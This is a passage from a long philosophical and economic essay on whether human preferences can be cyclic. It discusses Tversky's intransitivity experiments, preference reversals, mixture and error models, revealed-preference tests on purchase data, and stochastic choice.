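A cyclic part doesn't have to come from error either. As Jiang and colleagues point out, someone who judges options by several criteria can end up with a loop, just as a committee can. Suppose the customer ranks the drinks coffee, tea, juice for taste; tea, juice, coffee for price; and juice, coffee, tea for health. Given any two drinks, she takes the one that ranks higher on at least two of the three criteria. She will then choose coffee over tea, tea over juice, and juice over coffee without making a mistake.

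In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) offer a way to test whether a cyclic part is larger than chance would produce. They say that researchers nearly always assume there is none and rarely test the assumption. They applied their method to results from American professional basketball and found persistent cyclic patterns among the teams. A similar result for a person's choices would show that the cyclic part was not random error, but not whether it came from her preferences or from a regular bias in how she chose.

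### What a repair leaves alone

Examples with three drinks make the sceptic's case look stronger than it is. Suppose the café sells ten drinks, and only coffee, tea and juice form a loop. The customer ranks the other seven consistently, and puts each of them either above all three or below all three. There are 45 pairs of drinks, and so 45 arrows, of which 42 lie on no loop. Changing any of those 42 would not break the loop, so a repair that makes no unnecessary changes leaves them alone. The result is one of only three orders, out of 3,628,800 possible orders for ten drinks.

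Jiang and colleagues describe a similar pattern among a large group of gourmets. The group may have no consistent ranking of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or of caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly everyone may prefer anything in the second list to anything in the first. The group's ranking is then reliable only on a coarse scale. The same could be true of one person, who might rank holiday cottages inconsistently but still prefer all of them to a week in hospital.

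Having several admissible rankings is therefore different from having none. Surveyors could draw a mountain's edge in many equally good places, but they would agree that the summit is on the mountain and the nearest airport isn't. Similarly, we can say that the customer prefers one drink to another if it is higher in every admissible ranking. She then has a preference between most pairs of the ten drinks, but no settled preference among coffee, tea and juice. This falls short of the complete ranking that economists usually assume, but it is enough for most of her decisions.

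Sometimes the arrows even give us reason to prefer one repair. Suppose her choices rank the ten drinks perfectly, except that she chooses the last over the first. That one arrow puts every other arrow on some loop, so none of them counts as safe under the previous argument. But an observer can restore the ranking by reversing that arrow alone. Keeping it would mean reversing at least eight others, because each of the eight drinks in between ranks below the first and above the last. It would be unreasonable to call these repairs equally good, so the sceptic's claim that there is never a privileged way to repair a graph goes too far.

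A weakness of the reply is that some rules overturn majority choices even when those choices form no loop. Suppose the customer chooses coffee over tea 55 per cent of the time, coffee over juice 55 per cent, and tea over juice 95 per cent. Her majority choices form no loop, and coffee wins both its comparisons. But the average rule puts tea first, because tea averages 70 per cent across its two comparisons and coffee only 55.

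One objection to the rule is that it changes preferences that needed no repair. This is convincing if the arrows are her preferences, but less convincing if they are only evidence of how much she values each drink, because the size of a majority is then evidence too. Which repairs are acceptable depends partly on what a preference is, so a repair can't by itself settle what a preference is.

### Preferences made on the spot

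Many psychologists doubt that there is a graph to repair before anyone asks about it. Slovic (1995) argues in *The construction of preference* that people's preferences are often "constructed—not merely revealed" when someone asks for them. He and Lichtenstein had found that people reverse their preferences between two gambles when asked to price them instead of choosing between them.

Slovic borrows an illustration from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, in which three baseball umpires explain how they judge pitches. The first says he calls them as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing till I call them". In the first umpire's view, a preference is like a body temperature, which people may report with some bias, and this is close to the idea of a latent preference. In the second's, people know their preferences as they know the multiplication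 table. Slovic agrees with the third, whose view implies that a preference does not exist until a person expresses it.

We can find out which of two stones is heavier by putting them on opposite sides of a balance or by weighing each on a scale. If the instruments work, the two methods agree, which is part of our reason for thinking that stones have weights. With preferences, choosing between two options and matching them in value often give different answers. There may therefore be no single underlying preference that both methods measure, in the way that a balance and a scale both measure weight.

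Slovic limits his claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. In his view, people build their preferences among these options rather than looking them up on a "master list". For example, they may rely on whichever feature seems most important, ignore features the options share, or think of extra advantages for the option they are leaning towards. On this view, Savage may have been making a preference rather than finding one when he ignored the tickets that paid the same in both gambles.

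Someone who drinks coffee every morning has no need to construct a preference for it, and the thesis doesn't imply that she does. Slovic also reports that preference reversals disappeared in some experimental markets where people chose repeatedly, saw the results, and lost a lot of money if they were inconsistent. This result is compatible with both the latent-preference view, that these people discovered what they wanted, and the constructivist view, that the market trained them to give consistent answers.

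In *The Construction of Preference*, a later collection of papers, Lichtenstein and Slovic add that people construct preferences from whatever cues are available, even misleading ones. If so, some constructions are better than others, and the constructive view needs a way to judge them without referring to a hidden ranking. Slovic judges them by the process that produced them, which should be transparent, logical and free of arbitrariness. He and his colleagues recommend that economists who survey the public about the value of a wetland act like architects, helping people build a defensible answer, rather than like archaeologists looking for one that already exists.

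Doctors who give patients information and let them decide think of themselves as respecting preferences that the patients already have. But the philosopher Douglas MacLean concluded that if the conversation helps to create the preference, the doctor shares responsibility for it and has to avoid dominating the patient. A doctor who believed the preference already existed would also worry about bias, but could hope that a neutral explanation of the options would leave it unchanged.

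### A price with nothing behind it

The sceptic's comparison with market prices fits the constructive view well. A share's price depends on what traders are willing to pay and on how the exchange matches their orders. The same traders might produce a different price in another kind of auction, and neither price would be a distorted version of a true one. An analyst may estimate what the company's future profits are worth, but that is a different quantity, and traders can disagree with the estimate without misreading a price.

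Markets have errors just as people do, which weakens the opponent's reply to the sceptic that people, unlike prices, can recognise their own errors. An exchange may cancel a sale because someone typed an extra zero. To see that this was a mistake, it is enough to know that the trader meant to enter another number, without knowing the ideal price of the share. Similarly, when a customer asks for juice and then says she meant tea, her correction shows that her words failed to express her intention, but not that the intention belonged to a complete ranking of drinks.

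The comparison with prices is less helpful to the sceptic in one respect, because prices are not arbitrary. If no trader will pay more than 10 for a share, no ordinary auction will sell it for 50. Constructed preferences have similar limits. Someone who detests liquorice is unlikely to construct a preference for it, however the waiter words the question. Whatever sets those limits exists before the question is asked, and a defender of the mental view could reasonably call it a preference, though it may not rank every option.

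### A loop as indecision

A loop can also mean that a person hasn't made up her mind. Sandmann (2023), in *Irrationality and Indecision*, imagines a student, Sophie, who has to choose a major. She prefers physics to philosophy, philosophy to political science, and political science to physics. Decision theorists usually object to such a loop because a dealer could charge a person who has one for each swap and lead her back to where she started. But Sophie will choose only once, so this can't happen to her.

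Sophie has difficulty justifying her choice. She might require a subject that is at least as good as every other, or accept one as long as she prefers no other subject to it. None of the three subjects meets even the weaker standard. She could compare only physics and political science and choose political science, but she would have to ignore philosophy, which she prefers to political science and considers relevant.

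Sophie isn't indifferent, because if she liked all three subjects equally, she could justify choosing any of them. She can also compare the subjects, since she has a clear view about each pair. Sandmann therefore rejects the suggestion that someone with circular preferences has no preferences at all. Sophie may have good reasons for each of the three comparisons and still be unable to combine them.

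Sophie is provisionally undecided if she can find a way out of the loop that satisfies her. She might lower her standard or pick a subject at random. She might discover that she prefers mathematics to all three subjects, and then the loop would no longer matter because it would be below the top of her ranking. Or she might learn that philosophy students can take classes on quantum theory, which is what attracted her to physics, and she would then prefer philosophy to both of the other subjects. If no way out satisfies her, Sandmann calls her solidly undecided.

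The quantum theory case supports the third view, on which preferences are what a person would choose without error. Sophie had overlooked a relevant fact, and learning it removed the loop. The fourth view would be more plausible if Sophie knew everything relevant and her preferences still formed a loop. Reversing her weakest preference to give her a ranking would then make a decision for her rather than report one she had made.

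Sandmann's interpretation fits the café example less well. The customer chose between two drinks at a time, on different mornings, and ordered without difficulty. She may never have considered the three comparisons together, so she may have had nothing to be undecided about.

### Whether to become coherent

Even if people lack a coherent ranking, they might have a reason to acquire one. For example, someone who will face a long series of trades could lose money if her preferences run in a circle. In the online discussion *Against utility functions*, one commenter argues that this reason depends on what she cares about. A betting office exists to make money and should make sure that nobody can exploit inconsistent odds. Most people don't have such a single aim. Anyone who says they ought to be consistent needs a view about which preferences it would be better for them to have.

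The commenter's example is a man who wants a relationship when he is single and wants to be single when he is in a relationship. People also want food when hungry and not when full, so this pattern isn't necessarily inconsistent. Another participant suggests asking him about it. If he talks comfortably about liking variety, there is nothing to correct, but there probably is if he dislikes the pattern and gets defensive about it.

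Forcing him to be consistent might still make him worse off. A pill that stopped him switching would leave him either permanently single or permanently in his present relationship, and he might reasonably refuse both. One participant thinks the man always wants both intimacy and freedom, and notices whichever he lacks. If so, he needs a relationship that allows him more freedom, just as Sophie needed a philosophy course with some physics in it. An observer who only made his ranking consistent would miss this better option.

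A reason to become coherent is also not a reason to adopt any particular ranking. The café customer could become consistent by picking one of her three candidate rankings at random. So even a conclusive argument that she ought to have a coherent ranking wouldn't show that she already has one, or which of the three it is. Consistency can also do harm, since a person who pursues a foolish aim systematically may do more damage than one who pursues it half-heartedly and keeps changing her mind.

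### Judging institutions by opportunity

Economists have a practical reason to resist the fourth view. They usually judge how well a tax, a market or a cafeteria layout serves people by how far it satisfies their preferences. If those preferences are incoherent, this test may give no answer. Sugden, who with Infante and Lecouteux objected to the idea of a rational agent inside each person, has proposed a different test.

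Sugden (2004) proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people. *Taking psychology seriously*, a critical paper on his later book, explains that, on this view, everyone has an interest in having more opportunity, whether or not their decisions reveal well-ordered preferences. If the café adds milk to its menu and changes nothing else, the customer has an opportunity she lacked before. We can call this an improvement without deciding where milk comes in her ranking.

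Sugden also modelled an economy in which rational traders compete to profit from consumers who may be inconsistent. In equilibrium, the economy satisfies his criterion. He suggests that when traders compete, the overall effect of their exploiting people's loops is benign. A shopper who will pay too much for a swap gives rival dealers a reason to offer her the same swap for less. The result depends on that competition, so it offers no reassurance about a town with only one dealer.

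Some people would rather have fewer opportunities. Joe, with his sugar binges, might prefer a cafeteria that sold no cake. Sugden's criterion still counts the cake as an opportunity, because he thinks people should be responsible for how they use their opportunities. *Taking psychology seriously* calls the criterion a step in the right direction that does not take the insights of psychology far enough. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden defends giving opportunity priority over welfare and over particular ingredients of well-being, such as health and the feeling of being in control. He argues as a contractarian, someone who asks what terms people could each agree to from their own point of view instead of what a benevolent planner would choose for them.

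The proposal makes latent preferences unnecessary for some of the purposes that economists had for them, but it doesn't show that they don't exist. It works best when one set of opportunities includes another, and many changes give people one thing while taking away something else. Suppose the café replaces tea with juice, so the menu changes from coffee and tea to coffee and juice. Neither menu includes the other, so the principle that more opportunity is better doesn't rank them by itself. The customer's choices don't rank them either. She would take coffee from the old menu and juice from the new one, and she prefers juice to coffee, so the change seems to benefit her. But she also prefers the tea she lost to the juice she gained.

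## Whether people's choices really form cycles

The café customer's loop is made up, and a dispute about loops matters less if real people's choices seldom form them. Psychologists and economists have looked for loops in repeated choices between gambles, in the prices people put on things, and in records of what people buy.

### Gambles that differ by a sliver

The best-known evidence is an experiment that Amos Tversky reported in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He set out to show that people's choices would form a predictable cycle under the right conditions. He used five gambles, each of which paid a prize or nothing.

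| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the chance of winning as the shaded part of a disc and the prize as a printed number. Between neighbouring gambles, the shaded parts differed by only 1/24 of the disc, which was hard to see, while the prizes differed by 25 cents, which was easy to read. Someone who ignores such small differences in chance will take the bigger prize each time, choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. But the difference in chance between A and E is too large to ignore, so she may choose E over A. Her choices then form a loop, even though she has followed one rule throughout, going by the chances when they differ noticeably and by the prizes otherwise.

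Tversky wanted to know whether such loops could occur, not how common they were. He screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose choices leaned towards the predicted pattern. Each then chose between the gambles in every pair 20 times, and most produced the kind of loop he expected. When he asked them afterwards, none had noticed the loops, and some firmly denied that their choices could be circular and wanted to see the record.

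People rarely make the same choice 20 times out of 20, so Tversky needed a definition of a loop that allowed for variation. He used a condition called weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also choose A over C at least half the time. A person violates this condition when her majority choices form a loop.

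Violations can easily arise by chance. Five gambles make ten pairs, which allow 1,024 possible sets of majority choices, and only 120 of those fit a ranking. A student who chose by tossing a coin would therefore have a loop somewhere in her majority choices about 88 per cent of the time, ignoring ties. She would be much less likely to produce the particular loop that Tversky predicted, but each student's record still needs a careful statistical test because loops can arise by chance. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne devised a stricter test in 1985, and only one of the eight students clearly failed it.

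### A loop made from three rankings

Even a clear violation of weak stochastic transitivity doesn't prove that someone has cyclic preferences. The café customer might wake up each morning with one of three rankings, all equally likely, and choose by that ranking all day.

| Ranking that morning | Coffee or tea | Tea or juice | Juice or coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, tea, juice | Coffee | Tea | Coffee |
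| Tea, juice, coffee | Tea | Tea | Juice |
| Juice, coffee, tea | Coffee | Juice | Juice |

A person's majority choices over many mornings can form a cycle even if her preferences are transitive every morning. For example, she might choose coffee over tea, tea over juice, and juice over coffee, each two thirds of the time.

The same thing can happen in a group of people who never change their minds. Si (2026) points out in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that three equally large groups with these rankings would produce the same two-thirds majorities. This is the Condorcet paradox, better known from elections.

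Si also shows how pooled data can make people seem to have trouble comparing two options when they simply have different tastes. In an experiment on snacks, participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84 per cent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 per cent, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61 per cent. These figures satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but not the strong version, which requires the last percentage to be at least as high as the larger of the other two. One might conclude that KitKat and fruit snacks are unusually hard to compare. But the figures would be exactly the same if every participant had a fixed ranking and never wavered, in these proportions:

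| Ranking | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 58% |
| Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 3% |

A mixture of rankings can't explain every possible record, however. The customer's loop consists of three choices, coffee over tea, tea over juice, and juice over coffee. Any one ranking agrees with at least one of these choices and at most two. If she follows some ranking each time, the percentages of the time she makes each choice must therefore add up to between 100 and 200. Three majorities of two thirds add up to exactly 200, the most a mixture allows, so three majorities of 70 per cent would be impossible.

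Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, used this limit as a test. They argued that claims that individuals violate transitivity need evidence "beyond a reasonable doubt", and that the usual evidence falls short because it relies on weak stochastic transitivity. They re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that transitive mixtures could account for many of the apparent cycles. In their own experiment, 18 people chose repeatedly between gambles from several sets, including updated versions of Tversky's, and transitive mixtures fitted nearly all of the records.

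With five gambles, a record has to pass the test for every group of three gambles, and only about a twentieth of all possible sets of percentages pass. The good fit is therefore unlikely to be due to the test being too easy.

The customer who chose coffee over tea 60 per cent of the time, tea over juice 90 per cent, and juice over coffee 55 per cent has a total of 205. If these percentages are exact, they rule out a mixture of rankings, for which the total can't exceed 200. But if they come from a hundred choices between each pair, chance alone would typically move the total by 7 or 8 points, so an excess of 5 is too small to rule out a mixture.

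### Repeating the same loop

The limit on the total can mislead in both directions. Suppose someone chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent, and A over C only 60 per cent. The loop total is 90 + 90 + 40, or 220, which exceeds the limit, so she isn't following a mixture of rankings. But this doesn't prove that her preferences are cyclic. Si notes that a single ranking of A, B, C would explain her choices if she found A and C hard to compare and often got that comparison wrong.

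Staying within the limit doesn't prove that preferences are transitive either. Someone could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on half of all days, and the reverse on the others. She would then choose A over B 50 percent of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, for a total of 150. She passes the test easily, although her preferences are cyclic every day.

We can't identify her from percentages alone, because they don't show which choices she made together. Michael Birnbaum and his co-authors therefore examine whole patterns of choices. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) objected that Tversky's statistical analysis didn't allow participants to have different true rankings. Their alternative allows preferences to vary between people and to be cyclic. They ask each question twice to estimate how often people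 answer it by mistake.

Someone who slips one time in ten gives different answers to a repeated question 18 per cent of the time, so the experimenter can estimate the rate of slips from how often answers change. Suppose she ranks A above B above C and makes each of the three pairwise choices twice. We saw earlier that slips would give her a loop about 9 per cent of the time in each round, but they would give her the same loop in both rounds less than 1 per cent of the time. Someone whose real preferences form a loop, and who slips equally often, would repeat it about 53 per cent of the time. A repeated loop is therefore much better evidence of cyclic preferences than a single loop.

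Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) used this method to look for loops that two theories of risky choice had predicted. Very few people repeated an intransitive pattern, and nearly everyone's choices fit a transitive ranking with occasional slips. *Risky decision making* (2016), a study in the same tradition, reports that attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern had failed and that the earlier evidence for loops was "not decisive".

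This method and the mixture test rest on different assumptions about how people vary. In the mixture model, a person's ranking may be different each time she chooses. In the error model, she usually has one set of true preferences during a session and sometimes fails to act on them. Each side has criticised the other's assumptions, but they mostly agree that lasting cyclic preferences are rare in Tversky's gambles.

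### Lotteries in which each beats the next

Tversky's gambles may have been poorly suited to finding cycles, because they rely on people ignoring a difference they can see if they look closely. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries around the Steinhaus-Trybuła paradox, in which the first of three lotteries will probably pay more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first.

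For example, suppose that each of these lotteries has three equally likely payoffs, and that the draws are independent.

| Lottery | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 or 9 |
| B | 1, 6 or 8 |
| C | 3, 5 or 7 |

Lotteries A and B can come out in nine equally likely ways, and A pays more in five of them. B likewise pays more than C in five cases out of nine, and C pays more than A in five out of nine. Anyone who always picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, even if she misreads nothing and takes small differences into account.

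Butler and Pogrebna found that cycles could be the most common pattern of choices among their participants, even after considering explanations based on transitive preferences and random variation. They also found that people's choices between two lotteries did not fit their choices from larger sets in the way a stable ranking requires.

Slips cannot easily make a loop the most common pattern. Suppose that everyone has a transitive ranking and slips equally often on each pair. If they all share one ranking, more people will choose in line with it than in a loop, provided they slip less than half the time. The best case for accidental loops is a group split equally between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, because each is one slip away from the same loop. Even then, the loop becomes the most common pattern only if people slip on more than a third of their choices. That would be a high rate for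 lotteries this simple, although the calculation changes if some pairs are harder than others.

This makes Butler and Pogrebna's evidence more convincing than Tversky's, but such a loop may involve little or no preference. The three lotteries in the table each have an average payoff of 5. Someone who cares only about the average would value them equally, and might break the tie between any two by choosing the one more likely to pay more. Her choices would form a loop, but on the mental view she could truthfully say that she had no preference among the lotteries. To rule this out, an experimenter could add a small sum to the lottery she turned down and see whether she still turned it down.

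Researchers still disagree about what causes such cycles. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of theory. In one kind, people trade an advantage on one feature against a disadvantage on another, while in the other they use rules that don't involve such trade-offs. Either process can produce cycles, because people compare the features of two options directly instead of giving each option its own value.

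### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

Some of the most reliable evidence of inconsistency comes from people who choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down. In an example that Tversky and Thaler describe, one bet gave an 8/9 chance of winning $4 and the other a 1/9 chance of winning $40. The safer bet was chosen by 71 per cent of people, but 67 per cent put a higher selling price on the riskier one.

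Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported such preference reversals in 1971. In their first experiment, 127 of 173 students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal was much rarer, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the pattern.

In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result as it applied to economics. They listed possible explanations that would leave economic theory intact, such as a lack of real incentives, confusion, and participants' suspicion of psychologists. They ran the experiments themselves and paid some participants according to their decisions, but the reversals persisted and were, if anything, more common among those participants.

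A preference reversal looks like a loop if we assume that someone's price for a bet is the sum she considers equally good. Suppose a woman chooses the safer bet over the long shot but prices the long shot at $6 and the safer bet at $3.50. On that assumption, she prefers the safer bet to the long shot, considers the long shot as good as $6, prefers $6 to $3.50, and considers $3.50 as good as the safer bet. But if the prices people name don't match how they would choose between a bet and a sum of money, the reversal comes from faulty pricing and there is no loop.

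Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found a way to separate these explanations in 1990. They also offered people choices between each bet and a sum of money that lay between the two prices, such as $5 in this example. If the woman's preferences really form a loop, she will choose the long shot over $5 and $5 over the safer bet. If she has overpriced the long shot, she will choose $5 over it, although she said it was worth $6. There are four possible combinations of answers, which occurred in these proportions among the reversals they studied:

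| Long shot or cash | Safer bet or cash | Explanation | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | Cash | Loop in the choices | 10.0% |
| Cash | Cash | Long shot overpriced | 65.5% |
| Long shot | Safer bet | Safer bet underpriced | 6.1% |
| Cash | Safer bet | Both mispriced | 18.4% |

Nine reversals in ten therefore did not involve loops in people's choices. The most common cause was that people asked too much for the long shot. Tversky and his co-authors suggested that people naming an amount in dollars focus more on the size of the prize because it is also in dollars. Some of the remaining 10 per cent may have been mistakes, since each loop depended on three separate choices.

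Around the same time, Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden looked for loops using choices alone. Their theory that people anticipate regret predicted loops in one direction. They observed more loops in that direction than in the other, and argued that random mistakes would have produced both equally often.

But slips do not always produce the two loops equally often. Someone who ranks A above B above C needs only one slip to choose A over B, B over C and C over A, but two to produce the opposite loop, which will therefore be much rarer. If most people in the experiment had rankings one slip away from the predicted loop, that loop would have been more common even if nobody anticipated regret. *Risky decision making* classes this work as indecisive evidence, on the grounds that transitive models could also explain the data.

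### What purchases can reveal about loops

Experiments with gambles usually offer a few options chosen to produce a loop, while budget experiments cover a wider range of choices. In 2014 Syngjoo Choi and three other economists published results from 1,182 Dutch adults, each of whom made 25 decisions about how to divide money between two accounts. A random draw then decided which account paid out. The prices of the accounts varied, so the economists could test the choices against GARP, which forbids loops in the preferences that purchases reveal. The average efficiency index was 0.88, where 1 means perfectly consistent choices.

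This experiment can't test transitivity separately from direct contradictions because it has only two goods. With two goods, any cycle of purchases includes two that contradict each other directly.

To see why, suppose that a shopper who buys apples and pears makes three purchases that form a loop, but that no two of them contradict each other. Call the bundles D, M and C, according to whether apples were dear, middling or cheap relative to pears. Her purchases reveal a preference for D over M, M over C, and C over D. We can then compare the costs of C and D:

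1. When apples were cheap, she bought C although she could have afforded D, so C cost at least as much as D.
2. When apples were dear, she bought D and could not have afforded C, or these two purchases would contradict each other. So C cost more than D.
3. With only two goods, the middling prices are a blend of the other two sets of prices. So C must have cost more than D at those prices as well.
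4. But when she bought M, she could have afforded C and not D, again because no two purchases contradict each other. So D cost more than C, which is impossible.

The argument also works if the loop runs the other way. The economist Hugh Rose proved in 1958 that the result holds for loops of any length. The argument fails with three goods, because one set of prices need not be a blend of the other two. The café customer with changing prices was buying coffee, tea and juice, so her purchases could form a loop without any direct contradictions.

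In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment with three goods. Each of 154 people made 50 decisions about how to divide a budget between three accounts, only one of which would pay out. They knew that one account had a one-in-three chance of paying, but not how the remaining chance was divided between the other two.

Of the 154 people, 20 (13 per cent) satisfied GARP perfectly. The other 134 contradicted themselves directly at least once, by revealing a preference for one bundle over another and then the reverse. Only 25 people (16 per cent) had any loops that did not contain a direct contradiction. Dembo and colleagues calculated two efficiency scores for each person, one based only on direct contradictions and the other on loops of every length. The two scores differed for four people.

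Most of these contradictions were small. The median person's choices would have been consistent if differences of up to 3.6 per cent of the budget were ignored. The number of loops is a poor measure of how inconsistent someone is, because a single odd purchase can belong to a huge number of them. At the 90th percentile, there were 16 direct contradictions but 111,506 loops. A similar experiment with 168 people, in which all three chances were known, gave almost the same results.

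Dembo and colleagues treat a direct contradiction as a failure of completeness, and a loop with no direct contradiction as a failure of transitivity. This follows from their definitions, since someone who had a complete preference and always acted on it would never contradict herself directly. But a person could also contradict herself because she slipped or changed her mind between the two decisions, so the 134 people didn't necessarily have gaps in their rankings.

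The largest study, *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (Crawford and Pless, 2026), examined a year of purchases by 1,664 Danish households that scanned the barcodes of everything they bought. The average household shopped on 129 days and bought 488 different products.

Nobody records the price of something a household didn't buy, so about 98 per cent of the prices needed for the test were missing. Crawford and Pless filled each gap with a random draw from the prices at which that product had sold, and repeated the process 1,000 times. Each time, they calculated one efficiency score based on direct contradictions and another that also counted longer loops. The two scores differed in an average of 7.7 per cent of the draws. Crawford and Pless cite an earlier study in which the corresponding figure was 2.39 per cent, and conclude that transitivity makes little practical difference.

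The 7.7 per cent that they describe as the rate of violations due to transitivity is a share of simulated draws, averaged across households. It is not the share of households with cyclic preferences, or the share of their inconsistent purchases that belonged to longer loops. A draw counts the same whether the two scores differ very slightly or by half the budget.

The figure can miss loops. A household's score depends on its most wasteful contradictions. If it has a direct contradiction that wastes 40 per cent of its budget and a separate three-way loop that wastes 10 per cent, both scores will be 0.6, and the loop will not affect the comparison. This happened in Dembo and colleagues' data, where 25 people had loops without direct contradictions but only four had different scores. Longer loops may therefore be more common among the Danish households than 7.7 per cent suggests.

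It would also help to know how households that shopped at random would score. If they also had a low rate, the Danish figure would be no evidence that people have transitive preferences. Crawford and Tian point out that a longer loop is no more likely to arise by chance than a short one, because it requires several conditions to hold at once.

Crawford and Pless also found an average efficiency index of 0.51, as if households wasted nearly half their budgets. Earlier studies of supermarket purchases found averages of 0.97 and 0.99. Those studies grouped purchases by month and combined similar products, which Crawford and Pless think hid most of the inconsistencies.

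Daily records can also make sensible shopping look inconsistent. Suppose a household runs out of paper towels on Monday and buys more, when towels cost 10 and soap costs 8. On Tuesday it runs out of soap and buys more, when soap costs 10 and towels cost 8. These purchases violate GARP and give the household an index of 0.8, although it has wasted nothing. Crawford and Pless argue that inconsistencies caused only by using daily data would not be related to how people feel, whereas households that reported more worry had higher scores. That is some evidence that the index measures something real about people, but worried households may also shop on different days or store less at home.

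Households that described themselves as impulsive shoppers had more draws in which longer loops mattered, as one would expect if whims cause loops. But the effect was tiny, about half a percentage point for each point on the impulsivity score, and that score was the least reliable of the seven the study used.

We can't tell from purchases alone whether a household made a mistake or changed its mind. Crawford and Pless cite a proof that any purchase record that fits a shopper who has stable tastes but wastes money also fits one who wastes nothing but has changing tastes. They prefer to speak of waste because they can measure it from prices and quantities alone.

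### How common loops are, and which views this helps

A few people do seem to choose in cycles, especially when comparing lotteries such as Butler and Pogrebna's. But none of this evidence shows how often cycles occur in ordinary decisions. *Testing Transitivity* explains that researchers usually pick options for which a theory predicts a cycle. Cycles are presumably much rarer among options that weren't picked this way. The sceptic in the 2009 exchange was right that human preferences can contain cycles, but the evidence gives little reason to think that they usually do.

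People contradict themselves by choosing A over B on one occasion and B over A on another far more often than they choose in cycles. This is awkward for the behavioural view if a preference is a fixed pattern of choices, because almost everyone in the budget experiments broke the pattern. A behaviourist can reply that someone prefers coffee to tea if she usually chooses it over tea. But then a person who follows three transitive rankings in turn can have cyclic preferences, since she may usually choose coffee over tea, tea over juice, and juice over coffee.

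A defender of the mental view can say that she has transitive preferences that change. This seems a better description of her, but no one can directly observe whether it is true, because she makes only one choice at a time. Calling her preferences transitive this morning means that she would also have followed the same ranking when choosing from the pairs she wasn't offered. Behaviourists who count hypothetical choices can say this too, so the mixture model is a problem mainly for those who rely on records of actual choices.

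Preference reversals give some support to the view that preferences are what people would choose without error. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman identified most reversals as pricing mistakes because people's prices for the long shot conflicted with their choices between the bet and cash. Tversky's students, who denied that their choices were circular, also seemed to regard a cycle as something to correct. Neither result shows that people had the corrected ranking before they were asked. Treating the price as the mistake assumes that choosing is a better guide to what people want than pricing. Someone who thinks that people construct preferences when asked would instead say that the two questions produced different answers.

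The rarity of loops is also compatible with the view that people have no single coherent preference. The customer with three rankings never has a cyclic preference, but no drink is her favourite every morning. If each ranking is equally common, her choices support all three equally. The sceptic's opponent in 2009 could say that her loop comes only from changes between mornings, but the sceptic could still ask which morning's ranking is her preference.

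## Whether whims can be separated from preferences

A similar question arises with only two options, when no loop is possible. Suppose a woman faces the same choice 100 times and picks A 70 times and B 30 times. Perhaps she prefers A and sometimes picks B by mistake. Perhaps her taste changes from moment to moment, and she wanted B those 30 times. Or perhaps she likes variety and wants some of each. Economists call this stochastic choice and have a family of models for each explanation.

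### Three models of one record

In the simplest model of error, each option has a fixed utility u, and chance adds a random amount e every time she chooses. She picks A whenever

u(A) + e(A) > u(B) + e(B).

Under a common assumption about how the random amounts vary, the probability that she picks A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(u(B) − u(A))).

If the two options have equal utility, the probability that she chooses A is 50 per cent. It rises to 70 per cent when A's utility is higher by 0.85, and to 95 per cent when it is higher by 3. She therefore makes many mistakes when the options are almost equally good and few when one is much better.

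*Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2017) describes a psychological model of how such mistakes could arise. At each instant the person gets a noisy signal about which option is better and adds it to a running total. She chooses an option when the total reaches that option's threshold. She is more likely to choose the better option, but a run of misleading signals can bring the total to the other threshold first.

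In models of changing taste, her utility function varies with her mood or surroundings, and she makes no mistakes because she always picks the option with the highest utility at the time. P(A) is then the share of occasions on which A has the higher utility. The inequality above can describe her too, if e stands for a passing change in how much she likes each option. In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026), the random term covers both errors of perception and random preferences. An economist can therefore fit the formula to her choices without deciding whether e is a mistake or a whim.

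*Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli 2023) separates two ways a preference can change. A customer who orders tea because she has heard that the coffee is stale has learned something, but she still wants a good drink. If she has gone off coffee, the change is more fundamental. Strohmaier and Messerli also point out that someone who changes one preference may have to change others to keep her ranking transitive. This suggests a way to tell a change of taste from a slip. If the customer picks tea because she has gone off coffee, she should also be more willing than usual to pick other drinks over coffee, whereas a slip would affect only one choice. But a whim might pass before she could be asked about another choice, so this test might not detect it.

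In models of deliberate randomisation, a person prefers randomising between the options to simply picking one. For example, she might be unable to decide between two ways of valuing the options, and so want a plan that does as well as possible on whichever valuation is less favourable to it.

| | A | B | A 70% of the time, B 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One valuation | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| The other valuation | 4 | 14 | 7 |
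| Lower of the two | 4 | 0 | 7 |

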